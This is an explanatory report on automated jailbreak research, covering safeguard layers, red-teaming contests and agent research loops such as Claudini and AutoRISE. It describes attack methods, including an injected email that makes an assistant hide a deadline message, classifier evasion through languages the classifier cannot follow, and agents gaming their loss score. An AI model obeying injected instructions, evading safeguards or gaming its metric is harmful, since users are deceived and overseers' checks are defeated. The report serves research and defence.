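# Automated Research Agents and Jailbreaks: Search, Measured Gains, Defence and Disclosure

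## Jailbreaks, safeguards and red-teaming

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer. Their developers therefore add safeguards (any layer that prevents misuse). A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards exist to prevent. Red-teaming means attacking a system to help its defenders find weaknesses before others do. The practice comes from computer security. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) lists the usual complaints about doing it by hand: it takes skilled people, it is slow, and the coverage is patchy. The work is increasingly automated, most recently through the research loop, in which an AI agent proposes an attack method, tests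 it and builds on the result.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a school sets up a maths tutor using a language model and instructs it to give hints but never finished answers. A pupil who phrases a question in a way that gets the finished answer anyway has found a jailbreak. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as direct attacks because the attacker is the model's own user. If the same phrasing works on every exercise, in history and chemistry as well as maths, it is a universal jailbreak, which is one technique that works across many different forbidden requests.

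The difference matters because serious misuse rarely depends on a single answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), Davies contrasts the one-off toxic replies that people post online with a "recipe" that keeps producing accurate, harmful information over many exchanges. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested by then, with answers close in accuracy to those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In July 2026, however, the research group FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two withstood the attacks while the other two were jailbroken for under $300 each.

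Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection works against the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and these divert it from the user's task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message in the inbox contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does so, the summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

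NIST traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text meant as data can act as an instruction. SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, exploits a similar flaw.

Sources define prompt injection differently. NIST calls the email case *indirect* prompt injection and also defines a direct kind, in which the user does the injecting. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) follows draft wording for an international standard, which treats prompt injection as the general mechanism and jailbreaking as the special case in which the user supplies the input. Limiting the term to instructions hidden in what the model reads keeps it separate from jailbreaking. Figures from two papers may not be comparable if the papers use different definitions.

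### The layers around a deployed model

A company that hosts a model can put several safeguards between a user and a harmful answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence in depth, in which developers combine measures in training, deployment and later monitoring because any one layer may fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's measures under the same term in November 2026. Each layer works from different information, which largely determines what it can catch.

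In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests before release. The model can then judge a request using the whole conversation, in any language it can follow, but it ordinarily has no other information. It cannot tell that the same person asked a related question an hour ago from another account. NIST gives two broad reasons why refusal training fails even within a single conversation. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so a model may understand a request that resembles nothing it learned to refuse. Training a model to follow instructions also conflicts with training it to refuse some of them.

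Classifiers are separate models used to decide whether to block a request or a reply. An input classifier has only the request, and an ambiguous question may look the same whoever asks it. An output classifier also has the answer and can block it before the user receives it. OpenAI says its ChatGPT Images 2.0 system checks each finished picture in this way. A newer kind of classifier uses the model's internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers of this kind for sensitive domains, which can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it.

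UK AISI points out that when a classifier is weaker than the model it guards, an attacker may converse with the model in a language the classifier cannot follow. Coverage is also uneven, since a developer may build a classifier only for biological misuse, leaving other harmful requests much easier to get through. Stricter blocking also inconveniences honest users. OpenAI acknowledges this and lets people retry a prompt on a less capable model.

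Account enforcement relies on a customer's record instead of a single message. The provider can restrict or ban an account over a series of requests that seem innocent one at a time. It can also use what it learns about customers to change what the model refuses. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. But a pattern takes time to form, so early attempts go through, and a person with several accounts leaves only part of the pattern in each.

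Offline monitoring runs later still, on stored conversations. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so the provider can use slower models or human reviewers and can compare many conversations. It cannot take back an answer the user already has. These limits on enforcement and offline monitoring follow from when and where the checks run. Published measurements of what these checks miss are scarce, whereas outsiders can test refusals and classifiers by sending requests. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that sophisticated attackers get past current safeguards around half the time when they have ten attempts.

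### White-box and black-box access

The number of these layers an attacker faces depends on their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the responses. White-box access adds the model's internals, especially its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. NIST recognises a grey area between the two. Black-box access also varies, since some services return the probabilities of the words in a reply along with the reply.

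An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, which gives them white-box access. They can run the model on private hardware, inspect every intermediate calculation and change the weights. Most of the layers described above then stop working, including account enforcement, because the user doesn't need an account. UK AISI notes that basic techniques remove trained-in refusals cheaply, that the user can disable any accompanying classifier, and that the developer cannot patch a copy it no longer hosts.

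Open models also matter to the security of closed ones, because an attacker can develop an input on a model with published weights and then try it on a hosted service. NIST calls an attack transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. This is separate from whether a jailbreak is universal, meaning that it works across requests. Transfer is far from automatic. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and none had worked on any closed model.

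### From hand-written prompts to models that write them

People wrote the earliest chatbot jailbreaks by hand. They typed a message, read the reply, revised the message and shared the wordings that worked. Every step took human time and some skill.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreak wording. Their program used gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would move a model's output towards or away from a chosen result, to improve the input step by step without anyone having to invent a story or disguise. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so the search needs white-box access. Some of the inputs it produced also worked on closed systems, which made the work important beyond open models.

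Other researchers used language models to write the jailbreak prompts. The attacking model drafts a message, the target replies, and the attacking model uses the reply to revise its draft. This automated what people had been doing by hand, and it requires only black-box access. Dziemian and colleagues also mention attacking models that developers train specifically for this task. The security company Gray Swan built one, and Anthropic has used it to evaluate its own models.

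In all this work, people still decided what the program would search over, how it would score a candidate and when it would stop. In a research loop, an agent makes those decisions instead.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

Judging what automated attackers add requires a baseline for what people achieve without them. A competition that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with UK AISI as main sponsor and judging partner, provides a large-scale baseline. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful breaks across 22 language models and 44 target behaviours. The paper that followed, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports almost 2,000 participants.

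Entrants chatted with AI agents without knowing which company's model powered each one. Many of the agents had simulated tools, so entrants could trick them into forbidden actions as well as forbidden statements. The target behaviours fell into four groups: leaking confidential information, adopting goals that conflict with the agent's safety rules, giving out prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. In one scenario, the entrant had to get an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. The organisers added new behaviours each week. Automated judges first assessed each claimed break, and experts at UK AISI reviewed appeals. The organisers awarded $171,800 in prizes to 161 people for the number of breaks, speed and being first to break a particular model on a particular behaviour.

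Overall, roughly one attempt in 29 succeeded, or 3.4%. Success rates ranged from 1.47% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These rates are low for a single attempt, but they are weak evidence of whether a determined attacker eventually succeeds. Entrants broke every model on every behaviour. The five leaders tied at 924 unique breaks each and were separated only by speed. There are 968 possible pairs of the 22 models and 44 behaviours, so if a unique break means one such pair, the best human attackers had each broken about 95% of them within a month.

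The paper calls all of these attempts prompt injections, including those an entrant typed directly into the chat. On average, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time through direct chat and 27.1% of the time when the instructions were in outside material such as a log file. These two figures can be compared with each other, but not with the overall 3.4%, which was averaged differently.

The 62,000 breaks include many repeated uses of the same attacks. The prizes rewarded volume, so entrants with a working attack had good reason to try it on other models and behaviours. The paper reports clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least five behaviours and two models. One template, with only the request swapped, succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Reusing an attack took far less effort than finding one. When the organisers replayed 4,700 selected successful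 attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest, a single query broke between 20% and 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke close to 100% on most models.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attacks. UK AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, with its resistance to attacks from the competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the larger improvements in safeguards to deliberate investment by developers, for instance in separate classifiers.

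Gray Swan has repeated the exercise several times since. Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest on prompt injection in the narrow sense, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, entrants usually had to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks accumulated at a steady pace, with no sign that entrants were running out of ideas. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how often a single message can succeed.

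In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contests with AI agents in mind and $300,000 in prize money, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. By December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 challenges held since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. In the latest challenge, in the second half of November, entrants broke GPT-6.1 Terra on 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 11.4%.

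## What counts as an automated research loop

In an automated research loop, also called autoresearch, an AI agent develops a method. Researchers and companies use similar language for tools that do much less, including some that only adjust the numbers in a method people wrote. Anyone reading that AI "discovered" an attack therefore needs to know which parts of the work people had already done.

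### Karpathy's autoresearch

Several recent attack loops follow a design that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 for a purpose unrelated to jailbreaks. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) gave a coding agent the code for training a small language model and left it to improve the training overnight.

The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second holds the training code, which the agent can rewrite. The third holds written instructions, which the human edits. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether the score improved. If so, it keeps the change; otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. At that pace it runs about 12 experiments an hour.

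The five-minute limit makes the experiments comparable. Without it, the agent could improve its score just by training for longer. But a faster computer gets more done in five minutes, so people with different hardware can't compare their results.

VentureBeat reported that the agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and reduced the model's error measure from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a little under 3%. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that a longer, two-day run included 700 experiments, 20 of which produced improvements, and that the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Roughly one idea in 35 was useful, which is a poor rate for a human researcher but good enough for an agent that can work through the night.

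Some critics told Karpathy that this was just AutoML, a family of techniques that companies have used for years to search automatically for better model designs. Karpathy replied that the older techniques were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up online. The critics are right that trying changes and keeping the ones that score well is an old idea, but a language model can try a much wider range of changes and has some basis for choosing among them.

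Karpathy also suggested that agents could work in this way on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Attack success fits that description quite well, because a program can send a message to a model, have another model grade the reply and get a score in seconds.

### The parts of a loop

For jailbreak research, the agent has to be able to write and run code, because an agent that can only send messages can't change the procedure that produces them.

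It also needs a store of earlier work, or it will keep repeating itself. This store can be filled before the loop starts. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), which applies Karpathy's template to attack algorithms, gave its agent more than 30 existing methods and their results at the outset. A fixed budget keeps the comparison between old and new methods fair, as the five-minute limit does.

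The score is harder to get right. Suppose an agent is looking for ways to make the school maths tutor give finished answers instead of hints. If the score counts every reply that contains a number, hints with numbers in them also count, so the agent can reach 100% without learning how to get a finished answer from the tutor.

A held-out test addresses a different problem, which is that an agent working on the same ten exercises for hours may find something that only works on those ten. The researchers need to try the result on exercises the agent never used. This doesn't fix a bad scoring method, because if the researchers count numbers on the new exercises too, the hints will again look like successes.

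In Karpathy's original design, the agent sees its score after every experiment and uses it to select changes, so the score can't serve as an independent test. Trying the 20 changes on a larger model came closer to an independent test.

The last part is a human who may intervene. Karpathy's stated aim was research progress without any human involvement, but people usually keep the option of stepping in, as *Claudini* did in case the agent gamed its score or got stuck. A run with an occasional intervention can still be a research loop, but if people suggest the next idea every few experiments, it is hard to say that the agent is doing the research.

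### Four kinds of automation

People use "automated red-teaming" for at least four different things. They differ in what the search is allowed to change.

| Kind of automation | What the search changes | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a fixed method | Numbers inside the method, such as how often it uses each approach | The method itself, the choice of settings to vary, the score |
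| A model that writes attack messages | The wording of each conversation | Instructions on how to attack, the requests to try, the stopping point |
| An attacker trained by reinforcement learning | The attacking model's weights | The practice tasks, the reward, the training procedure |
| An agent that revises the attack method | The program that produces the attacks | The starting material, the score, the budget, the agent's instructions |

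In this report, an agent runs a research loop only if it revises the method. This definition does not rank systems by strength, since a well-trained attacker may succeed more often than a loop that has found nothing useful, and a loop may spend most of its time tuning numbers.

### Attackers that converse and attackers that learn

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem before they answer. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in Nature Communications, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether such models can jailbreak other models by talking to them. Four reasoning models each received written instructions, then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, without supervision, on each of 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, and it required guidance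 detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score at least once across the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not that 97% of conversations succeeded. Results varied widely by target. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so for two of the 70 (2.86%), even with all four attackers' results pooled. Success rates also varied by attacker, from 90% for DeepSeek-R1 to 12.86% for Qwen3 235B, which often revealed its tactics to the target or confused its role with the target's.

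People supplied most of the method in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues. The researchers had refined the attacking models' instructions through extensive pretesting, and those instructions suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to handle a refusal. The models mostly used the suggested strategies and added little creativity of their own. When the researchers replaced the instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the models did not appear able to succeed. The attacker's ability also mattered, since a non-reasoning model given the same detailed instructions drew only four top-scoring replies out of 900.

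The experiment was not a research loop, because the instructions stayed the same whatever happened in the conversations. Hagendorff and colleagues did not compare their attackers with earlier methods, and they describe their contribution as conceptual rather than comparative. The 97% figure therefore cannot show that reasoning models are better attackers than earlier automated methods.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights. The model makes many attempts, a program rewards the successful ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot this way in *David vs. Goliath*. Slingshot had no tools and could only send messages to its target, an agent in a simulated workplace with access to tools such as email and banking. An attempt succeeded if the agent used a tool in a specified forbidden way. The simulation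 could check this directly, which avoids the errors that judges make when interpreting replies.

After training, Slingshot succeeded on 67.0% of attempts at 41 held-out tasks. Before training, the same model succeeded on 1.7% when given instructions on how to attack. The untrained model needed about 52 attempts on average for its first success on a task it could solve at all, compared with 1.3 for Slingshot.

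The contrast is real, but the choice of tasks exaggerates it. Nellessen and Kachman deliberately chose test tasks on which an untrained attacker almost always failed, so the baseline was certain to be low. They also made their 575 tasks by changing names and phrasings in a set of hand-written scenarios, so a held-out task may closely resemble a training task.

The training carried over unevenly to other models. Slingshot succeeded on 56.0% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an untrained attacker with plain instructions already reached 40.7%. Against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, Slingshot succeeded 1% of the time or less, slightly worse than the untrained attacker. It had apparently learned the weaknesses of one model family, some of which other models share.

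Slingshot settled on single short messages, though its designers had expected it to develop elaborate persuasion over several turns. This is a discovery of a kind, but people had written the practice tasks and the reward, which included partial credit for coherent attempts. When they removed that credit, success on the held-out tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. Slingshot could not have detected this problem and changed its own reward, whereas an agent running a research loop could have, if the reward were part of the code it was allowed to edit.

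### Agents that rewrite the method

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), from a team at Microsoft, directly adapts Karpathy's design. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code edits a program that generates attack messages, and a separate evaluation that the agent may not change runs the attacks for five minutes. Three judge models from different companies vote on each reply. Attack success makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety and coverage of different harms and targets. The agent keeps an edit if the score rises and otherwise reverts it. It also records why it thinks each edit helped or failed.

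The most informative experiment compares three versions of this agent with different permissions. The first could only tune numbers, the second could also add new attack templates to a library, and the third could rewrite anything in the program. All three started from the same nine techniques and ran for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. Over the final 13 cycles, average attack success was 46% for the tuning version, 64% for the library version and 79% for the unrestricted one.

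This is decent evidence that freedom to revise the method helps, and it answers the AutoML objection better than an argument about definitions could. But it comes from one target, and the paper describes a single 30-cycle run of each version. The advantage over the library version also depends on the measure. The unrestricted agent was mainly more consistent, and its best cycle reached 85%, compared with 83% for the library version.

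Gautam and colleagues then did two full runs, one against four moderately resistant models and one against two harder ones. The runs took about 15 hours in total and cost $116 in model usage fees. The team selected 200 successful attack messages from each run and sent them to 11 models, including five that neither run had used. On those five, the messages from the easier run succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for the strongest existing collection of attack messages.

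The average covers a wide range, from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1-mini is also a close relative of GPT-4.1, one of the models the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the averages across the other four models are 28.0% and 19.5%, and AutoRISE's lead shrinks from 17 points to 8.5. The comparison also favours AutoRISE because the team sent the existing messages exactly as published, whereas an attacker using an older method could have adapted it to each target.

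The agent relied less on the techniques the researchers had supplied when the target was harder. In the easier run, three of those techniques produced 90% of the jailbreaks. In the harder run, the supplied techniques stalled at a 1% to 2% success rate, and the agent added two others that produced 97% of the jailbreaks. But its instructions had included a list of techniques and some hints about harder models, and at least one of the two additions closely resembles a published attack. The agent clearly worked out which techniques to use and how to make them work, but it is much less clear whether it invented any.

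A loop like this can produce a better program without explaining why it works. If a stored attack fails after an update, testers can't tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or the update only broke that particular attack. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) designed the loop in *Agent Hacks Agents* to address this problem. Before writing an attack, their agent must record why it expects the target to fail and what evidence would refute that explanation. It then runs the attack in an isolated environment, and a helper agent checks the explanation against the record of the run.

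An explanation enters the final store when it has at least three confirmations and (c + 1)/(n + 2) is at least 0.6, where c is the number of confirmations and n is the number of tests with a clear result. Three confirmations in four such tests meet the threshold (4/6 ≈ 0.67), but three in five do not (4/7 ≈ 0.57). At least one of the confirming attacks must also have caused the harmful outcome. These rules make it harder for one lucky success to become a general claim.

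The targets were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents in everyday use that can change files and run commands. Both ran on models from other companies (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so the results may not carry over to the same products running Claude or GPT models. The loop found 117 explanations across 18 settings, which combined three benchmarks, three models and two agents. One is that a series of routine edits can together remove a security check.

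For the final test, Mao and colleagues froze the store and allowed one attack on each held-out task, without feedback. Attacks based on the stored explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time. The best of five earlier search methods, an adapted version of AutoRISE, reached 32.8%.

Two other comparisons in the paper make the lead look smaller. The benchmarks' own published attacks, which require no search, succeeded 37.0% of the time when averaged over the same settings. That is more often than any of the five earlier search methods, and on one benchmark these attacks slightly beat the new loop. The models running the searches also differed. The loop ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the earlier methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to write attacks during the search. When the team reran the loop on Qwen against one target model, it tied with the best earlier method at 70.0% on one benchmark and led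 by about one point on another and 11 points on the third. That rerun left out AutoRISE. The loop's design probably helps, but a good part of the 14-point lead may come from the models running it.

One of the paper's experiments also shows why a held-out test belongs in the definition. Every ten rounds, a separate critic agent reviews the stored explanations for weak hypotheses and signs of gaming. In one setting, removing the critic reduced success during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but reduced success on the held-out tasks by 17.8 points.

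The explanations also suggest what to repair. Mao and colleagues patched the conditions that made the attacks possible, and attack success on one benchmark fell by 41 points when they replayed existing attacks. They did not report rerunning the loop to look for attacks designed against the patches, so the patches may work less well against an attacker who knows about them.

### Agents that run existing attacks

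Some systems have an agent run attacks that it does not revise. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) gives an agent control of three published multi-turn attack methods, and the agent decides when to continue and when to abandon an unpromising line. In a test of 200 harmful requests on one small open-weight model, one of these methods succeeded on 76.0% of requests under the agent's control and 65.0% in its original form. The agent succeeded on 47 requests where the original method failed, and failed on 25 where the original succeeded. This usefully automates decisions that a skilled operator makes during a test, but it is not a research loop because the next test starts with the same three methods.

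The security company Dreadnode sells access to a platform with a larger version of this idea. A user describes in ordinary language what to test. An agent then chooses from a catalogue of more than 45 attacks and 450 ways to transform a message, writes the code to run them and compiles a report. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who are all from Dreadnode, claim in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that this reduces weeks of work to hours.

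The claim rests on one case study. The agent tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 68 harmful goals, running 674 attacks in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code by hand. No human team did the same job, so the "weeks" half of the claim is an estimate. The report acknowledges that it doesn't formally compare the agent's choices with those of experts. It also says that a full assessment would take longer than the case study, probably days, based on the company's internal experience. The tool plausibly saves a lot of time, since writing and connecting test code is tedious, but the case study doesn't measure how much.

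The report's 85% attack success rate needs similar care because it appears to count some refusals as successes. The rate matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full and partial jailbreaks total 421, so at least 152 findings must have been refusals. The report also classes exactly 152 findings as low severity, which suggests that these are the refusals.

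Dreadnode's agent writes and runs code, and it keeps earlier results within a session. But the code mostly assembles attacks from the catalogue, and the case study includes no held-out test of a new method. The agent's user can also ask for a different attack after seeing the results, in which case the human makes the research decision.

### Algorithms that people spend months designing

If a team spends months designing an attack algorithm that can then find thousands of jailbreaks without further help, is the research automated, or only its execution? The gradient search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 finds jailbreaks without human help once started, and so does Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a more recent attack from researchers at UK AISI.

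Under the definition used here, only the execution of the algorithm is automated. The algorithm searches for inputs, but people spent months developing it by coming up with ideas, testing them and throwing most of them away. Calling the whole process automated research would leave out that work.

People design automated research loops, and their share of the work is easy to underestimate. Before AutoRISE could run, Gautam and colleagues had to choose the starting techniques and the score. Their first grading rubric counted too many harmless replies as jailbreaks. They discovered this by checking it against 1,100 human-labelled examples, then wrote a new rubric. The $116 figure excludes all of this work. With the first rubric, the agent might have spent 15 hours optimising for harmless replies that were miscounted as jailbreaks.

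So the difference is partly one of degree. The finished algorithm also can't show whether the search was automated, because a person and an agent could in principle arrive at the same code. To find out, one has to check the record of the search for who proposed the changes and who decided which to keep.

The distinction matters when an attack stops working. If a developer fixes the weakness behind a human-designed algorithm, running the algorithm again is easy but useless. Its designers have to work out why it failed and devise another attack, which may take another few months. An agent in a research loop can start on that problem the same day. It may well fail, but the attempt takes much less human time.

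## The Claudini experiments

*Claudini* is the fullest public study of a research loop applied to jailbreaks. Six researchers released it in March 2026, within weeks of Karpathy's template, and published a much revised version in November. They wanted to know whether an agent could improve on the attack methods people had been refining since Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreak wording in 2023. All the methods the agents produced need white-box access, so both main targets are models with published weights.

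### How the team ran the loop

The agent starts with working code for 33 earlier methods. In each round it writes a new method, runs it through a fixed evaluation, and records the result along with ideas for the next attempt. A run lasts about 100 rounds. The agent tries to lower the loss, a proxy score that tends to fall as an attack gets closer to working.

A proxy such as the loss is useful because an attack either succeeds or fails. An agent that breaks none of its ten test cases learns little about whether its last change helped, while a drop in loss from 5 to 3 suggests that it did. But an agent may also find ways to lower the loss without improving its attacks, which happened more than once in these experiments.

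The team fixed the number of experiments in a run and the amount of computation each attack could use. They counted computation in arithmetic operations, so a faster computer gives no advantage, unlike under Karpathy's five-minute limit. They did not limit how much the agent could think between experiments. One GPT-5.5 run used about 260 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and took around 19 minutes per experiment, or about 32 hours for 100 experiments. All the agents ran on subscription accounts, so a small research group could afford such runs.

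The agents were compared with earlier methods, both with their original settings and after tuning by Optuna, a standard program that searches for better settings without changing the method itself. Optuna had 100 trials for each method it tuned, about as many as an agent had for its entire run. The comparison with the tuned methods is more important, because an agent that beat only the untuned ones might just have found better settings, which Optuna can do without a language model.

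The team removed the parts of the earlier methods that were specific to jailbreaking, which may have weakened the baselines. The baseline results are therefore not necessarily what the complete published attacks would achieve.

### The jailbreak result

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model for content moderation. The agents developed their methods on one set of queries, and the team tested the methods on 40 others, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best agent-made method succeeded on 32 of the 40 held-out queries (80%), while the best earlier method succeeded on 19 (47.5%).

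A lead of 13 queries out of 40 is large, though the 80% is somewhat inflated because it is the score of whichever variant did best on the test itself. The best method from the team's first run against this model reached 75%, so the result does not depend on a single lucky run.

The result concerns one open model of modest size, and the team claims no more than that. When discussing misuse, they write that the results "do not represent a step change in jailbreak strength".

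### The prompt injection result

The agents could not practise on the second target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The model distinguishes the user's instructions, which it should trust, from other material, which it should not. The team took methods the agents had developed on smaller models, using an artificial task unrelated to prompt injection, and applied them to 50 harmless user requests with an injected instruction in the untrusted material. An attack succeeded if the model obeyed the injection instead of the user.

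The best methods from two of the agents succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 41 (82%) for the best earlier method after tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model, the two agents' methods succeeded in 92% and 84% of cases. The larger model was easier to break, but the team ran it in a compressed form and the smaller one at higher precision, so the figures don't isolate the effect of size.

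This is arguably the more impressive of the two results, because the agents had no opportunity to learn the target's quirks.

The agent's versions did better on some models than on others, however. The team also measured loss on held-out cases of the practice task across five models. Averaged over all five, the two best versions from an Opus 4.6 run had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method. On Llama 2 the earlier method did better, with a loss of 3.16 against 4.17 and 4.49 for the agent's versions. On Llama 3 the agent's versions had losses of 0.40 and 0.77, against 2.01 for the earlier method.

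Meta built Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3. The agents had never practised on Llama 3, so their methods did transfer, but to a model family on which they happened to work particularly well. If Meta had built its hardened model on something that behaved more like Llama 2, the lead might have been smaller or disappeared. The team describes Llama 3 as unrelated to the practice models, which slightly overstates the difference, since one of them was its predecessor.

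This test also differs from an attack on a deployed assistant because the team fed tokens directly to the model. If someone wrote the same attack as ordinary text, the model's software might divide it into different tokens, and the attack might stop working. The 100% result therefore applies to an attacker who controls the model's raw input, which is more control than someone has when planting instructions in an email or on a web page.

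### The March and November figures

The ICML machine-learning conference lists two abstracts for *Claudini*, with different results. The March abstract reports success rates of 40% against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with at most 10% for existing methods, and 100% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 56%. The November abstract has the newer figures.

| Target | March: agent's best | March: earlier methods' best | November: agents' best | November: earlier methods' best |
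|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40% | at most 10% | 80% | 47.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 82% |

On the first target, the agents' lead barely changed in absolute terms, from at least 30 percentage points in March to 32.5 in November, but as a ratio it fell from at least 4:1 to about 1.7:1. On the second target, the lead fell from 44 points to 18. It could not have grown because the agents were already at 100%.

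The two texts do not explain why the baselines rose, so both explanations here are guesses. The November version's main results give 75% for the best method from the first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, while an appendix still gives 40% for what seems to be the same method. If the method didn't change, the evaluation did, in some way that made attacks succeed more often, which would have raised the earlier methods' results too. Better tuning is another possible cause, at least for Meta-SecAlign, where the November paper says the 82% comes from a tuned method and the March abstract says only "best baseline".

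The November figures are better to quote because they compare the agents' attacks with stronger baselines. The team warns that comparing a new attack with untuned methods can exaggerate how new it is. Tuning alone reduced the best earlier method's loss on held-out practice cases from 4.02 to 2.45. Some of the progress reported in earlier attack papers may also have come from tuning rather than new ideas.

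### Taking away the library

To find out how much the agent's results depended on earlier research, the team ran the loop without the library of 33 methods. Opus 4.6's best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the library.

The best earlier method had a loss of 1.70 on the same task after Optuna tuned it. Without the library, Opus 4.6 did worse than this conventional tuning of a human-designed method. Its result was still respectable for about 100 attempts, since it beat the best untuned method, which had a loss of 3.78. But the agent's advantage over conventional tuning depended on having access to the human work.

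This matters more for credit than for security. The agent did not replace the researchers who wrote the 33 methods, so a fair description of its achievement has to include them. An attacker wouldn't need to repeat their work, though, because the methods were already public and the team released its own implementations of them.

### Changing the agent

The team repeated the practice task with four models. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, both from Chinese companies, ran in a third coding tool, OpenCode.

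| Source of the method | Loss in development | Loss on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, with one shortcut excluded | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best earlier method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 are effectively tied on the held-out cases, since results varied from case to case by much more than the 0.02 difference between them. GPT-5.5 was only slightly ahead of the tuned earlier method. GLM-5.1 was clearly behind the tuned method and not far ahead of the untuned one, though it had the same library and budget as the others.

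The order was similar against Meta-SecAlign-70B, where Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6 reached 100% and GPT-5.5 reached 92%. GPT-5.5's ten-point lead over the tuned earlier method is larger than its loss would suggest, as loss and attack success are only loosely connected.

One of the four agents did worse than Optuna, so a research loop does not guarantee progress. The table is not a reliable ranking of the models, because each one ran in a particular coding tool, which may have helped or hindered it. The table also contains only each agent's best version, so it cannot show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the runs.

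### Mostly recombination and tuning

The team traced how each version grew out of earlier ones, and this history shows that most of the improvement came from merging published methods. In the first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, Claude had combined ideas from two of these methods by its eighth version, and every later version built on that combination. Kimi K2.6 worked similarly, trying several mergers and then developing the best one. GPT-5.5 instead put several existing methods into one program that switched between them as the attack progressed.

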